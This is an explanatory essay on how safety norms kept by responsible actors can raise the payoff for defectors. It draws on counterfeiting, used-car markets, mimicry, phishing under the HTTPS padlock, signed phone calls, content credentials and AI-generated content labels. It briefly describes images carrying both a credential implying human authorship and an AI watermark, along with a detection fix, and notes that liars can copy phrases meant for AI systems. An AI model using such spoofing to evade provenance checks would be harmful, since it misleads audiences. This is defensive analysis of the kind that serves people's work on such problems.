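# When safety norms followed only by responsible actors raise the payoff for defectors

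## How one party's compliance can pay another to defect

A safety norm is a shared rule of conduct for preventing harm. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted several, such as labelling the images their systems make, turning away customers with dangerous requests and holding back systems that fail safety tests. Many of these norms bind only the companies that choose to follow them. Sometimes one group's compliance raises what everyone else can earn by behaving badly. Compliance by half the industry may therefore remove less than half the problem, and may even be no better than no compliance.

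Counterfeiting is a familiar example, since forging a banknote is profitable only because nearly all other notes are genuine. A European Central Bank press release, *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026), reports 14 counterfeits for every million genuine notes in circulation. At that rate few shopkeepers check carefully, which makes forgeries easier to pass. Somalia has printed no new notes since its state collapsed in 1991, and by one estimate nearly 98% of its shilling notes are counterfeit, according to Radio Dalsan's *Last Shilling Standing* (2026). The report covers Mogadishu traders who had stopped taking the notes, though forgery was not the only reason, as many notes were also falling apart. *The monetary mechanism of stateless Somalia* (Luther, 2015) describes how, as forgeries were imported in large numbers, the largest note fell from 30 US cents in 1991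 to 3 cents in 2008. Its value eventually settled at the cost of producing another one, which left forgers no profit.

### What a defector earns

A defector, in what follows, is any actor who ignores a norm that others follow, whether or not it ever promised to follow it. The defector's payoff is

P × V − k − qF

where P is the chance that the violation succeeds, V is what success is worth, k is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that someone catches the defector and F is the penalty. For a forger, P is the chance that a shopkeeper accepts the note, V is its face value and k covers paper, ink and labour.

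The expression simplifies one from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. An offender receives income Y if he is not convicted and Y minus the penalty F if he is. For a risk-neutral actor, the expected income is Y − qF, and replacing Y with P × V − k gives the expression above. Becker showed that a percentage increase in the chance of conviction deters risk-seeking offenders more than the same percentage increase in punishment, while the reverse holds for risk-averse offenders. The simplified expression has no separate term for conscience, which Becker included in a catch-all variable with legal income and everything else that affects a person's willingness to offend.

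Other people's compliance also affects the payoff only through P or V. It raises P when it makes an audience trusting, as genuine banknotes do, and V when it leaves more for the defector to take. If most fishing boats respect a catch limit, a boat that ignores the limit catches more fish, though it is no more likely to get away with it.

### Payoff, temptation and harm

"Defectors earn more" and "the norm does damage" are different claims that need different measures. The defector's payoff is the expression above. The gain from defecting is that payoff minus what the same actor would earn by complying, and it determines whether defecting is tempting. Total harm is the combined harm done by all defectors.

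Suppose that 100 sellers each offer one item to one buyer, and all of them put the same safety seal on it. Honest sellers test the item first, which costs 20. Defectors print the seal without testing, which costs 3, and run a 2% risk of a fine of 100. Buyers trust the seal at a rate equal to the share of sellers who are honest, so if half are honest, a buyer believes the seal half the time and otherwise walks away. A sale brings a defector 100 and an honest seller 110, because satisfied customers sometimes come back. A buyer who trusts a false seal loses 100.

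| | 10 honest sellers | 50 honest sellers | 90 honest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a buyer trusts the seal (P) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Defector's payoff | 5 | 45 | 85 |
| Honest seller's payoff | −9 | 35 | 79 |
| Gain from defecting | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Total harm to buyers | 900 | 2,500 | 900 |

The defector's payoff keeps rising as more sellers become honest, but the gain from defecting shrinks because trust helps honest sellers slightly more than it helps cheats. Total harm rises and then falls. It is worst in the middle, because with 10 honest sellers hardly anyone believes the seal or loses money on it, and with 90 few cheats remain. When the norm spreads from a tenth of this market to half, the harm nearly triples, even though cheating becomes less tempting for each seller.

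If honest sellers instead work under long contracts that pay them 30 whatever buyers think of the seal, with everything else unchanged, the gain from defecting becomes −25, then 15, then 55. Every additional honest seller now makes cheating more tempting to the rest. We therefore can't judge temptation from the defectors' payoff alone. Temptation grows only if other people's compliance adds more to the value of breaking the norm than to the value of keeping it.

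These numbers are invented, and real buyers do not adjust their trust so exactly, but the rise and fall in total harm does not depend on the particular figures. Becker modelled harm as rising with the number of offences. When the offence is deception, harm also depends on the victims' trust, because a false seal does no harm if nobody believes it.

### Why this is not ordinary free riding

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without paying for it. Suppose each household that contributes to a flood wall pays 5, and each contribution is worth 2 to every household in the valley. If m other households pay, a household that keeps its money receives 2m, while one that pays receives 2m + 2 − 5. Free riding therefore leaves a household 3 better off, however many others pay. Other households' contributions benefit free riders and contributors equally, so they don't change the incentive to free ride.

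A forger can make money only if honest notes are in circulation. Other people's compliance therefore raises the return on forgery itself, whereas in the valley it only adds to a benefit that everyone gets anyway.

Real cases, including AI development, often mix the two. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes careful development as a collective action problem in which many companies would prefer to be careful but competition rewards speed. The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is "Low Exposure", which means that a company loses little if it cooperates and others do not. Another is "Low Advantage", which means that a company gains little by failing to return the cooperation of others. A commitment can meet the first condition but not the second, because a company may lose almost nothing by keeping it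 while others gain a great deal by ignoring it. A company that looks only at its own losses will not notice that gain.

Askell and colleagues also analysed companies as though profit were their only motive. They said they did not find this plausible and meant it as a kind of worst case. The same caution applies to the payoff expression, which gives the size of the reward for defecting, because some actors will decline it.

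### Good cars and bad cars

The classic account of honest sellers enriching dishonest ones is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes a used-car market where owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Since buyers cannot tell the cars apart, good and bad ones must sell at the same price, which depends on average quality. An owner who brings a good car to market therefore raises the price for everybody, including the owners of lemons, and most of the reward for quality goes to sellers as a group. In the terms used above, honest sellers raise V for dishonest ones.

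In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But if the price is 1, owners whose cars are worth more than 1 keep them. The cars still on offer have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw too. The average quality falls to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price p, the average quality is p/2 and buyers value it at 3p/4, which is always less than p, so no car sells. If owners knew as little as buyers and buyers had enough money, the cars would sell, and each sale would create an average of half a unit of value.

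This led Akerlof to include in the cost of dishonesty both the money that cheated buyers lose and the legitimate business that society loses when dishonest sellers drive it away. The bottom row of the table above covers only the buyers. It omits the ten honest sellers in the left-hand column, who lose 9 apiece and would presumably give up.

How far this goes depends on the numbers. If Akerlof's buyers had valued cars at more than twice what owners did, the market would have stayed open. Akerlof called the car market a "finger exercise" and did not claim it was realistic.

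This problem is a case of adverse selection, the tendency of a poorly checked offer or scheme to attract the least desirable participants. The term comes from insurance. When an insurer raises the price of a health policy, the healthiest customers drop out first, because they know better than the insurer how little they need it. The remaining customers are sicker, so the insurer must raise the price again. Akerlof's evidence for this was thin. In a 1956 survey of American families, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 and 31% of those over 65, which fits the theory but would also fit other explanations.

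Akerlof's example of village credit in India is closer to the problem of safety norms. Large city banks lent at 6 to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50%. An outsider who borrowed in the city to lend in the village was still likely to make a loss, because the moneylender knew every borrower personally and the outsider, who did not, would tend to attract the bad risks. A careless lender therefore does worse when a careful one works in the same village. But when the harm from a bad customer falls on somebody else, as it can with a dangerous product, a careless seller has no such reason to regret the extra business.

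### Copying a warning

Akerlof's example ends in collapse, but in nature honest and dishonest signals can coexist. Some butterflies are poisonous or foul-tasting, and birds learn to avoid their colours. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species evolves similar colours and gains protection without the poison. The protection weakens as the mimics become more common relative to the harmful species, because birds that keep finding these colours on edible butterflies have less reason to avoid them. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a 2026 review, describes this as negative frequency dependence.

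Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, tested the idea in two forests. In each, they set out 500 paper models of a harmful butterfly, 500 of its copy and 500 of an edible butterfly with no disguise. The models had soft plasticine bodies that keep the marks of a bird's beak, and the researchers checked them daily for four days. In Costa Rica, where the real harmful species was only about 1.6 times as common as its copy, birds attacked 6.0% of the harmful models, 11.2% of the copies and 10.4% of the undisguised ones, so the resemblance gave no protection. In Ecuador, where the researchers recorded 84 real butterflies of the harmful species and only one copy, birds attacked 2.0% of the harmful models, 1.8% of the copies and 3.4% of the undisguised ones.

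The effect runs in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is uncertain. In Ecuador the copies suffered nine attacks in all. The two forests may also have differed in their birds and in the other food available, and biologists presume that the "harmful" species is toxic but have not measured its toxicity in adult butterflies. There is also no fixed point at which copying stops working. Finkbeiner and colleagues saw protection fail when copies made up 38% of the two species combined, but in a 1960 experiment with caged starlings, copies were still protected at 60%.

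Abundant honest signals also let poorer copies succeed. In *Mimicry on the edge*, a study of snakes, Harper and Pfennig (2007) reasoned that natural selection should favour even poor copies where the dangerous species is common, but only good ones where it is rare. For a human defector, k would similarly fall as the sign became more trusted, because a poorer fake would pass.

*Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, a 2008 simulation study, notes that mimics can draw attacks onto the species they resemble, much as dishonest sellers spoil the market for honest ones. In the simulation, however, the absolute number of harmful prey mattered more than their ratio to mimics, and the damage could shrink sharply when birds had plenty else to eat. The comparison with trade needs some care, because a mimic benefits when a cautious bird leaves it alone, while a forger loses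 when a cautious shopkeeper refuses the note.

Some norms work the other way and expose those who break them. If nearly every company publishes its safety tests, one that doesn't stands out, so q rises with compliance. Banknotes do a little of this too. The ECB advises anyone who receives a suspicious note to compare it with one they know is genuine, which is easy when genuine notes are everywhere. Where compliance does help defectors, it can do so in several ways. Forgers exploit the trust that honest users have built up in a mark, and labels on AI-made content can make unlabelled fakes more believable. Loosely checked certificates attract the firms that most need cover. Liars can copy the phrases that developers reserve for telling their AI systems the truth. Customers whom careful providers refuse can go to careless ones, and a company that keeps racing gains ground while its rivals hold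 back.

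## Forging a mark that honest users have made trusted

Here, a mark is any sign people use to recognise something as genuine, safe, honest or made by AI, such as a seal, a label or a digital signature. A few assumptions are enough to work out how many forgers a trusted mark will attract.

### How many forgers to expect

Suppose that H honest users and F forgers display the same mark, and that each of them deals with one member of the public. Forging costs k, which now includes the expected penalty, and a forger whom somebody believes gains V. As with the safety seal earlier, people believe the mark at a rate equal to the honest share, H/(H + F). As long as forging pays, more forgers join in. Each newcomer makes the public slightly more suspicious, much as birds grow bolder when copies of a poisonous butterfly become common. Entry stops when a forger only breaks even:

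V × H/(H + F) = k

Solving for F gives

F = H(V/k − 1)

If V is 100 and k is 80, 1,000 honest users attract 250 forgers. The public then believes the mark 80% of the time, so a forger takes in 80 on average and spends 80. Another 1,000 honest users make the mark more believable until another 250 forgers arrive. The forged share then returns to 20%, because it equals 1 − k/V, which does not depend on H.

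| Honest users (H) | Cost of forging (k) | Forgers (F) | Forged share | People deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 250 | 20% | 200 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 500 | 20% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 53 | 5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 90% | 900 |

The defector's payoff is zero in every row because new forgers compete away any profit, so it is a poor measure of harm. The number of people deceived doubles when honest use doubles. This did not happen in the earlier market of 100 sellers, where each seller who turned honest reduced the number of cheats by one. Here the forgers come from outside the market, and their supply is unlimited. Harm per honest user stays the same, though, so if the mark was worth having at 1,000 users, it is probably still worth having at 2,000.

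Raising the cost of forgery works best when forgery is already expensive. Increasing the cost, k, by 19%, from 80 to 95, removes 79% of the forgers. If forging costs only 10, raising the cost by a fifth reduces the number of forgers only from 9,000 to 7,333. This is a problem for digital marks, which people can often copy for almost nothing.

### Banknotes and the people who inspect them

The formula greatly overpredicts the counterfeiting of US notes. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) assembled records of about 14 million counterfeit US notes, most of them from the Secret Service. Its figures imply that a fake $20 note costs its maker about $9.30 on average, including expected punishment. With V at 20 and k at 9.30, the formula predicts that more than half of all $20 notes are fake, but only about one US note in 10,000 is.

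In Quercioli and Smith's model of counterfeiting, each person who receives a banknote decides how much effort to put into checking it, and each counterfeiter decides how much to spend on quality. Somebody who accepts a fake loses money only if the next person spots it, so checking is more worthwhile when others check too. A counterfeiter cares only about how closely people will inspect his own fake, not how many others are in circulation.

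If people are careless, counterfeiting is profitable and newcomers add fakes until the public looks harder. If people are very careful, counterfeiters lose money and leave, and the public relaxes. The share of fakes settles at the level that gives people just enough reason to keep checking:

share of fakes = marginal cost of checking ÷ (chance of discovery × value of the note)

The number of genuine notes does not appear in this formula either, so if a country doubles its cash and nothing else changes, it should get twice as many fakes and the same forged share. That share is far smaller than in the simpler formula because checking is so cheap. Quercioli and Smith estimate its marginal cost at about a quarter of a cent for a $100 note and less for other notes, so even a slight risk of loss makes people check.

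The data fit this account fairly well. Each year the public found about 2 fake $1 notes and 72 fake $20 notes for every million notes in circulation. A higher value attracts counterfeiters but also makes people look more closely, and for the largest notes this scrutiny can outweigh the attraction. The rate for €500 notes was less than a tenth of the rate for €200 notes, though American notes, which stop at $100, show no such fall.

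When Canada introduced multicoloured notes in the 1970s, the rate at which fakes turned up in circulation fell temporarily by 93% to 99%, depending on the denomination. Anyone could see the colours and few counterfeiters could print them, so it is hard to separate the effect of easier checking from that of harder forgery. Scanners and colour printers later made forgery easier. Excluding fakes of Colombian origin, digital methods produced 14% of the fake $20 notes found in circulation in 1995 and 98% in 2004.

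In the model, heavier penalties reduce counterfeiting but also make the public less vigilant, because people have less to fear. Making items easier to check doesn't have this drawback, since people catch more fakes with less effort and counterfeiters respond by making fewer and worse ones. Both results depend on the recipient being able to inspect the item and bearing the loss if it is fake, which is not the case for many marks.

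### Branded goods

Buyers often can't check the quality of branded goods until they use them. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Counterfeit-Product Trade*, modelled this with blue jeans. Firms in one country build a reputation for good jeans, while firms abroad make only basic ones and can sew on a famous label. Customs officers catch some fakes at the border. A forger breaks even when the price of the branded jeans, multiplied by the chance of getting past customs, equals the cost of making a pair.

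In this model, more honest sales do not attract more forgery. If more people buy branded jeans, the number of fakes stays the same and their share of the market falls. This is because forgers compete with other manufacturers for scarce managers and skills. Each additional forger raises costs for all of them, so entry stops at a fixed level of output however many people want the brand.

The effect of honest use on the number of forgeries therefore depends on what forgers need. The number may hardly grow if they need something scarce, such as skilled engravers, but it can grow in step with honest use if they need only a computer and a free account. Wider honest use does not raise the share of marks that are forged in any of these models.

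Grossman and Shapiro also found that forgery can do damage even when nobody sells a fake, so a count of forgeries would miss this damage. In some conditions, honest firms change their prices and quality just enough to make copying unprofitable, and buyers get a worse deal than they would if copying were impossible. The market for good products can also disappear altogether. The paper's example is Louis Vuitton's withdrawal from the Italian handbag market after intense competition from counterfeiters.

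In the model, more border inspection reduces the market share of fakes. But it can leave the importing country worse off, because it may push honest firms to raise quality further than buyers would like.

### What the browser padlock meant

From the 1990s, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), a post by Google Chrome's security team, explains that the icon meant nobody could read or alter the traffic between the browser and the site. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from a certificate authority, which confirms that the applicant controls the web address. For an ordinary certificate, the authority does not check whether the applicant is honest. A phishing site, which imitates a bank or another trusted organisation to collect passwords, can therefore get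 a certificate and offer its victims a secure connection.

Most users read much more into the padlock icon than a secure connection. *It builds trust with the customers*, a Google study by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, asked 1,880 Americans what the padlock meant. Only 11% chose connection security alone, 59% chose it together with other protections, and 30% chose only protections that the padlock did not offer. About half thought the padlock meant that they could safely enter data on the site.

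Phishers adopted the padlock quickly. The security company PhishLabs found HTTPS on fewer than 3% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2016 and about 25% a year later (APWG, 2018), then on 49% in the third quarter of 2018 (Krebs on Security, 2018). The share slipped to 46% in the next quarter and rose to 58% in early 2019, according to Global Security Mag's *Phishing of SaaS and Webmail Brands Surpasses Phishing Attacks on Payment Brands*. It had reached 75% by the time of APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2020*, and by 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS.

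These are shares of phishing sites that had the padlock, whereas the forgery formula uses the share of padlocked sites that were phishing. That share could have stayed very small throughout, because honest sites were adopting HTTPS at the same time. Chromium Blog notes that 14% of the million most popular sites supported it in 2013. By 2023, more than 95% of the pages people opened in Chrome on Windows used it. The figures therefore show that the padlock stopped distinguishing phishers from honest sites, but not how many people it deceived.

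### Did the padlock make phishing more effective?

Ma, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, tested this by emailing a fake security warning to 266 IT staff at a university, who did not know they were in an experiment. The email linked to a copy of the university's login page. Half of the staff, chosen at random, received an HTTPS link and the rest an unencrypted one. Among those who opened the email, 72.0% of the HTTPS group clicked the link, compared with 60.0% of the other group. On the fake site, 58.0% entered a password with HTTPS and 55.6% without.

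Neither difference was statistically significant. Only about 57% of the emails showed any sign of being opened, which left a small sample, and IT staff may know more about padlocks than most people do. The result is compatible with a real effect on clicks or with none. The Google study cites the result as showing that more people fell for the HTTPS version, without adding that the difference could have been due to chance.

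The Google researchers found a much larger effect, but on what people said they would do. They showed participants a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and varied the icon at random. Of those who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. Most of the gap came from people who noticed the missing padlock. Only 17% of them would have continued, compared with 61% of those who did not mention it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues warned that people may think about the icon more when a survey asks them to judge a shop than when they browse normally. They also described an earlier experiment with simulated online banking in which every participant entered a password after the padlock had disappeared.

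Taken together, these experiments make it plausible that the padlock helped phishers, but they don't establish by how much.

### Why phishers adopted it

Phishers might have taken up HTTPS because honest sites had made the padlock trusted, but there are other explanations, including the falling price of certificates. Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites* points out that site owners used to buy certificates, which made HTTPS expensive for criminals, until several services began giving them away. *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021) examines 8.8 million phishing addresses from 2015 to mid-2020 and dates the steepest growth in HTTPS phishing from 2018, when the number of free, automated certificates also began to surge. In the terms used above, k fell for everyone, which attracts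 forgers even when the mark is no more trusted than before.

Some phishers also got the padlock without trying. John LaCour of PhishLabs said in 2019 that most phishing pages were on hacked legitimate sites. If a site's owner had set up HTTPS, the phisher's page had the padlock too.

That can't be the whole explanation. For two of the most imitated brands, PhishLabs found that nearly three-quarters of HTTPS phishing sites in late 2017 were on web addresses that the attackers had registered themselves, so hacked sites were a minority. A PhishLabs manager remarked that this was well above the general rate of HTTPS use, but the first figure is the share of HTTPS phishing sites that belonged to attackers, while the second is the share of all sites that used HTTPS. To show that attackers sought out the padlock, one would need to compare the share of their own sites that had it with the share among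 new honest sites of the same age.

Phishers had another reason to adopt HTTPS, because Chrome had begun to display "Not secure" beside the address of sites without it. A phisher without HTTPS would have lost victims, so many may have adopted the padlock only to avoid that loss. Phishers as a group may have earned no more in 2020 than when hardly any site had a padlock, even though each of them was better off with one than without. Honest adoption still contributed to that advantage, since browsers could hardly have warned people about unencrypted sites while most of the web was unencrypted.

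The expected penalty was also low. Kim and colleagues posed as phishers, applied to certificate authorities for certificates and then reported the abusive ones. The industry's rules require an authority to revoke a certificate after it learns of misuse, but the authorities rarely did so. They also failed to check for suspicious web addresses.

### Removing the padlock

The phishers' certificates were genuine but certified something narrower than people believed, so there was no forgery to make more difficult. Charging for certificates again would have raised k, but it would also have discouraged honest sites from using encryption, which protects visitors from eavesdroppers whether or not the visitors understand the icon.

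In May 2023 Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock that September with a "tune" icon, which people associate with settings. Chrome kept its warning for sites without HTTPS, which is harder to exploit than the padlock was because a phisher gains nothing by displaying it. The padlock drew attention to the few sites with HTTPS when it was rare, but once nearly every site had it, users learned something useful only when it was missing.

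Honest businesses could lose orders while people get used to the change. In the Google survey, 53% of participants who saw the tune icon would have continued with their order from a legitimate shop, compared with 74% of those who saw the padlock.

### Signed phone calls

Fraudsters often display a false number when they call, so US phone companies have introduced a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call begins marks it with a digital signature and a grade. An A means the company knows the caller and confirms the caller's right to use the number. A B means it knows the caller but cannot confirm that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

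Calls with higher grades are less likely to be robocalls, or automated calls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, collected the figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products, so the figures may not be typical of the whole country.

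The company that signs a call also chooses its grade, a weakness that the average doesn't show. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of those calls. Some of the A-graded calls may have been legitimate, but a company that carries so much unwanted traffic has an obvious reason to grade generously. A is also by far the most common grade, so even a low rate of abuse produces many A-graded robocalls. TransNexus' figures imply that roughly four in ten signed robocalls carried an A.

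The mark has one advantage over the padlock, which is that a signature identifies the company that made it. Others can then see which companies vouch for bad callers, as TransNexus did in its ranking. Signing therefore raises q in the payoff expression, the chance that someone catches the defector, but only for defectors who sign. Just 54.8% of the calls in the August data arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had seen. While so many ordinary calls arrive unsigned, a missing signature gives people little reason for suspicion.

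TransNexus measured how many robocalls carried each grade, but not whether a good grade makes people more likely to answer or believe a call. Its figures therefore can't show whether signing has raised the payoff from a dishonest call.

### Content credentials and watermarks

Content credentials apply the same idea to images and other media. They are signed records, attached to a file, of where it came from and how it was edited, and they usually follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe Photoshop and some Leica, Nikon and Sony cameras support them. A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still be false.

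Several AI developers, including Google and Meta, also use invisible watermarks, which are faint signals in the image that software can detect. The industry presents credentials and watermarks as two layers of protection. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed that a single image can carry both a valid credential that implies human authorship and a watermark that identifies it as AI-made. Each passes its own check because neither check takes account of the other, and producing such a file doesn't require breaking any encryption. The researchers knew of no verification system in use that compared the two.

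The proposed fix is software that reads a file's credential, looks for a watermark, and flags the file if the two disagree. In a test, it correctly classified all 3,500 images, including some that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

That is a strong result for a narrow problem. The researchers made all the images with one AI model, used one kind of watermark, and signed the files with their own certificates. A checker that accepts only approved signers would presumably have treated those signatures as unknown. More importantly, the comparison works only if the image has a watermark. The proposed software could not distinguish an AI image with a misleading credential and no watermark from an honest photograph. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators in which 38% had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. They also cite research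 showing that determined attackers can remove many invisible watermarks.

The repair nevertheless addresses the right variable because, like the Canadian colours, it makes checking easy. A platform can check every file automatically, so the result does not depend on how closely each viewer looks. The repair also adds no burden for honest users, whereas a higher price for credentials would discourage some of them.

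People could misread content credentials as they misread the padlock. If most images with credentials come from news photographers and reputable software, people may start to treat a credential as a sign that an image is real, which would make a misleading credential more valuable. An interface could reduce that risk by showing who signed the file and what they stated, rather than a general symbol of authenticity. A named signer also has something to lose, as a phone company does, but only if someone is willing to withdraw its permission to sign. Certificate authorities rarely did this when Kim and colleagues reported abuse.

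## Labels on AI-generated content

Defectors break a labelling norm by leaving the "AI-generated" label off their content, since hardly anyone wants to forge one. They can benefit from other people's compliance in two ways. First, audiences trust labelled content less, so creators who use the label lose trust that defectors keep. Second, once many AI images carry labels, people may assume that an unlabelled image is a photograph. This second benefit comes from the implied authenticity effect, in which people become more likely to believe that unlabelled content is real when other content carries an AI label.

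### How much an unlabelled fake can gain

Imagine a feed of 50 real posts and 50 deceptive AI posts. Readers can't tell them apart by looking, but they know how many of each there are and disbelieve anything with an AI label. Real posts never carry the label, while a share c of the AI posts do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that an unlabelled post is real:

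P(real | no label) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − c)) = 1/(2 − c)

If readers believe unlabelled posts at exactly this rate, the results are as follows.

| | No AI posts labelled | Half labelled | Nine tenths labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI posts | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Belief in an unlabelled post | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| Successful deceptions | 25 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| Real posts that readers believe | 25 | 33.3 | 45.5 |

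The labelling norm raises the chance that an unlabelled fake is believed from 50% to 91%. Since a labelled fake deceives nobody, the gain from defecting rises by the same amount. By both measures the norm makes defection more attractive, yet total harm falls by more than four fifths, and honest photographers are believed far more often.

Labels remove fakes from the unlabelled pool without adding anything to it. With u unlabelled fakes, the number of successful deceptions is 50u/(50 + u), which always falls when u does. Harm therefore falls as compliance rises, whereas in the market for safety seals, where the seal started with very little credibility, harm peaked at intermediate compliance.

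New fakes could reverse this. If readers notice them and become more suspicious, deceptions exceed 25 again only when the feed has more than 50 unlabelled fakes, over 45 more than the 5 in the right-hand column. If readers don't notice and go on believing 91% of unlabelled posts, 28 unlabelled fakes are enough.

Higher returns might well attract newcomers. In the forgery formula from the previous section, they keep arriving until a fake only breaks even. If 50 fakes was already the break-even number before labelling, new fakes would replace the labelled ones until belief was back at 50% and 25 deceptions succeeded. Entry would stop there, so labelling would leave the number of deceptions unchanged. Labels increase deception in this example only if readers are slow to notice that the unlabelled pool has changed.

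### The German experiment

The idea comes from a 2020 study in which Pennycook and three co-authors put fact-checkers' warnings on some false news headlines and found that people became more willing to believe headlines without a warning. They called this the implied truth effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan looked for a similar effect with AI images.

The researchers recruited 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 and showed each twelve posts in Instagram's style. Six were real photographs from news outlets. The other six were images made or altered with AI that had spread on social media, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 292. One group saw no labels. In the second, three of the six AI images were labeled "AI-generated", and in the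 third, three were labeled "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

| | Change on the 0–1 scale | Change in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 | −0.27 | −0.42 to −0.13 |
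| AI images labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 | −0.28 | −0.39 to −0.17 |
| Unlabelled images, when others had labels | +0.019 | +0.057 | +0.014 to +0.100 |

The implied authenticity effect was real but small, about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. The label's wording made no detectable difference.

The experiment happened to have the same proportions as the middle column of the Bayes example. With three of six AI images labelled, six of the nine unlabelled posts were real, so a perfect reasoner who knew the proportions would have raised their belief in the unlabelled posts from 50% to 67%. Participants raised theirs by about 2 points instead of 17. They also cut their belief in labelled images by only 9 points. Neither result is very surprising, because nobody had told participants how many posts were fake or whether every fake would carry a label, and an AI-made picture can illustrate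 an event that did happen.

Belief rose by 0.024 for unlabelled real photographs, which was statistically significant, and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not. If that pattern is right, most of the effect consisted of people correctly trusting real pictures, as in the bottom row of the Bayes table. But the difference between the two increases was not significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the question.

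As a rough estimate, labelling does more good than harm once more than about 17% of AI images carry labels. This assumes that each label reduces belief in an image by about 0.092 and that each unlabelled AI image gains 0.019, the larger, pooled figure. If the gain is instead 0.031, the top of the pooled effect's confidence interval, the break-even point rises to 25%. The true break-even point may be lower, since people who see fewer labels probably infer less from a missing one.

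The main weakness of this estimate is that it counts every image equally. People who set out to deceive are the least likely to use labels, so the images that gain credibility may be much more harmful than those that lose it. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that the absolute size of the effect matters as well as its ratio to the direct effect, because a small increase in belief can add up across a platform.

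The study has other limitations. The participants as a group were highly skilled internet users, and only 2.3% were 55 or older. The experiment measured belief but not sharing. The paper also defines exposure inconsistently, in one place as seeing a label at any point in the survey and in another as having already seen one before rating a post. Posts appeared in random order, so if the first definition was used, some ratings counted as exposed were given before the person had seen any label, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

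Fact-checking research has found a similar effect, though not in every study. In the first of the 2020 experiments, warnings lowered belief in flagged headlines by 0.032 on the same 0–1 scale and raised belief in unflagged headlines by 0.011, about a third as much. A 2023 study of labels on news by Sietsema and colleagues found no increase in the credibility of unlabelled misinformation.

### What honest disclosure costs

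The other reward for leaving a label off is avoiding the loss of trust that comes with disclosure. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, disclosing AI use reduced trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Softer disclosures also reduced trust, including those saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked the result.

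Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further still when somebody else reveals the AI use, for instance with a detector. That gives people a reason to disclose, but only if the chance of exposure is high enough. If disclosure costs L and exposure costs L + E, concealment is cheaper on average whenever

q × (L + E) < L

where q is again the chance that someone catches the defector. Say that disclosure costs 20% of a client's trust and exposure costs 30%, a figure invented for illustration. Concealment then pays unless the designer expects to be caught more than two times in three.

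The measured penalty for disclosing AI use is larger in money than in trust. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to state how their projects used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, used keywords to identify AI projects before and after the rule, and compared the change in their funding and backer numbers with the change for all other projects. They estimate that the rule cut the money AI projects raised by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. This estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. If backers were turning against AI during those months for other reasons, the rule did not cause all of the decline.

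The loss was greater for projects that relied more on AI. Specific and credible statements reduced it, while very enthusiastic ones made it worse. In four further experiments with edited versions of real disclosures, Wang and Liang traced this to doubts about the creator's competence and to suspicion that the creator was using AI deceptively as a selling point. An honest creator can therefore recover part of the loss by explaining exactly what the AI did.

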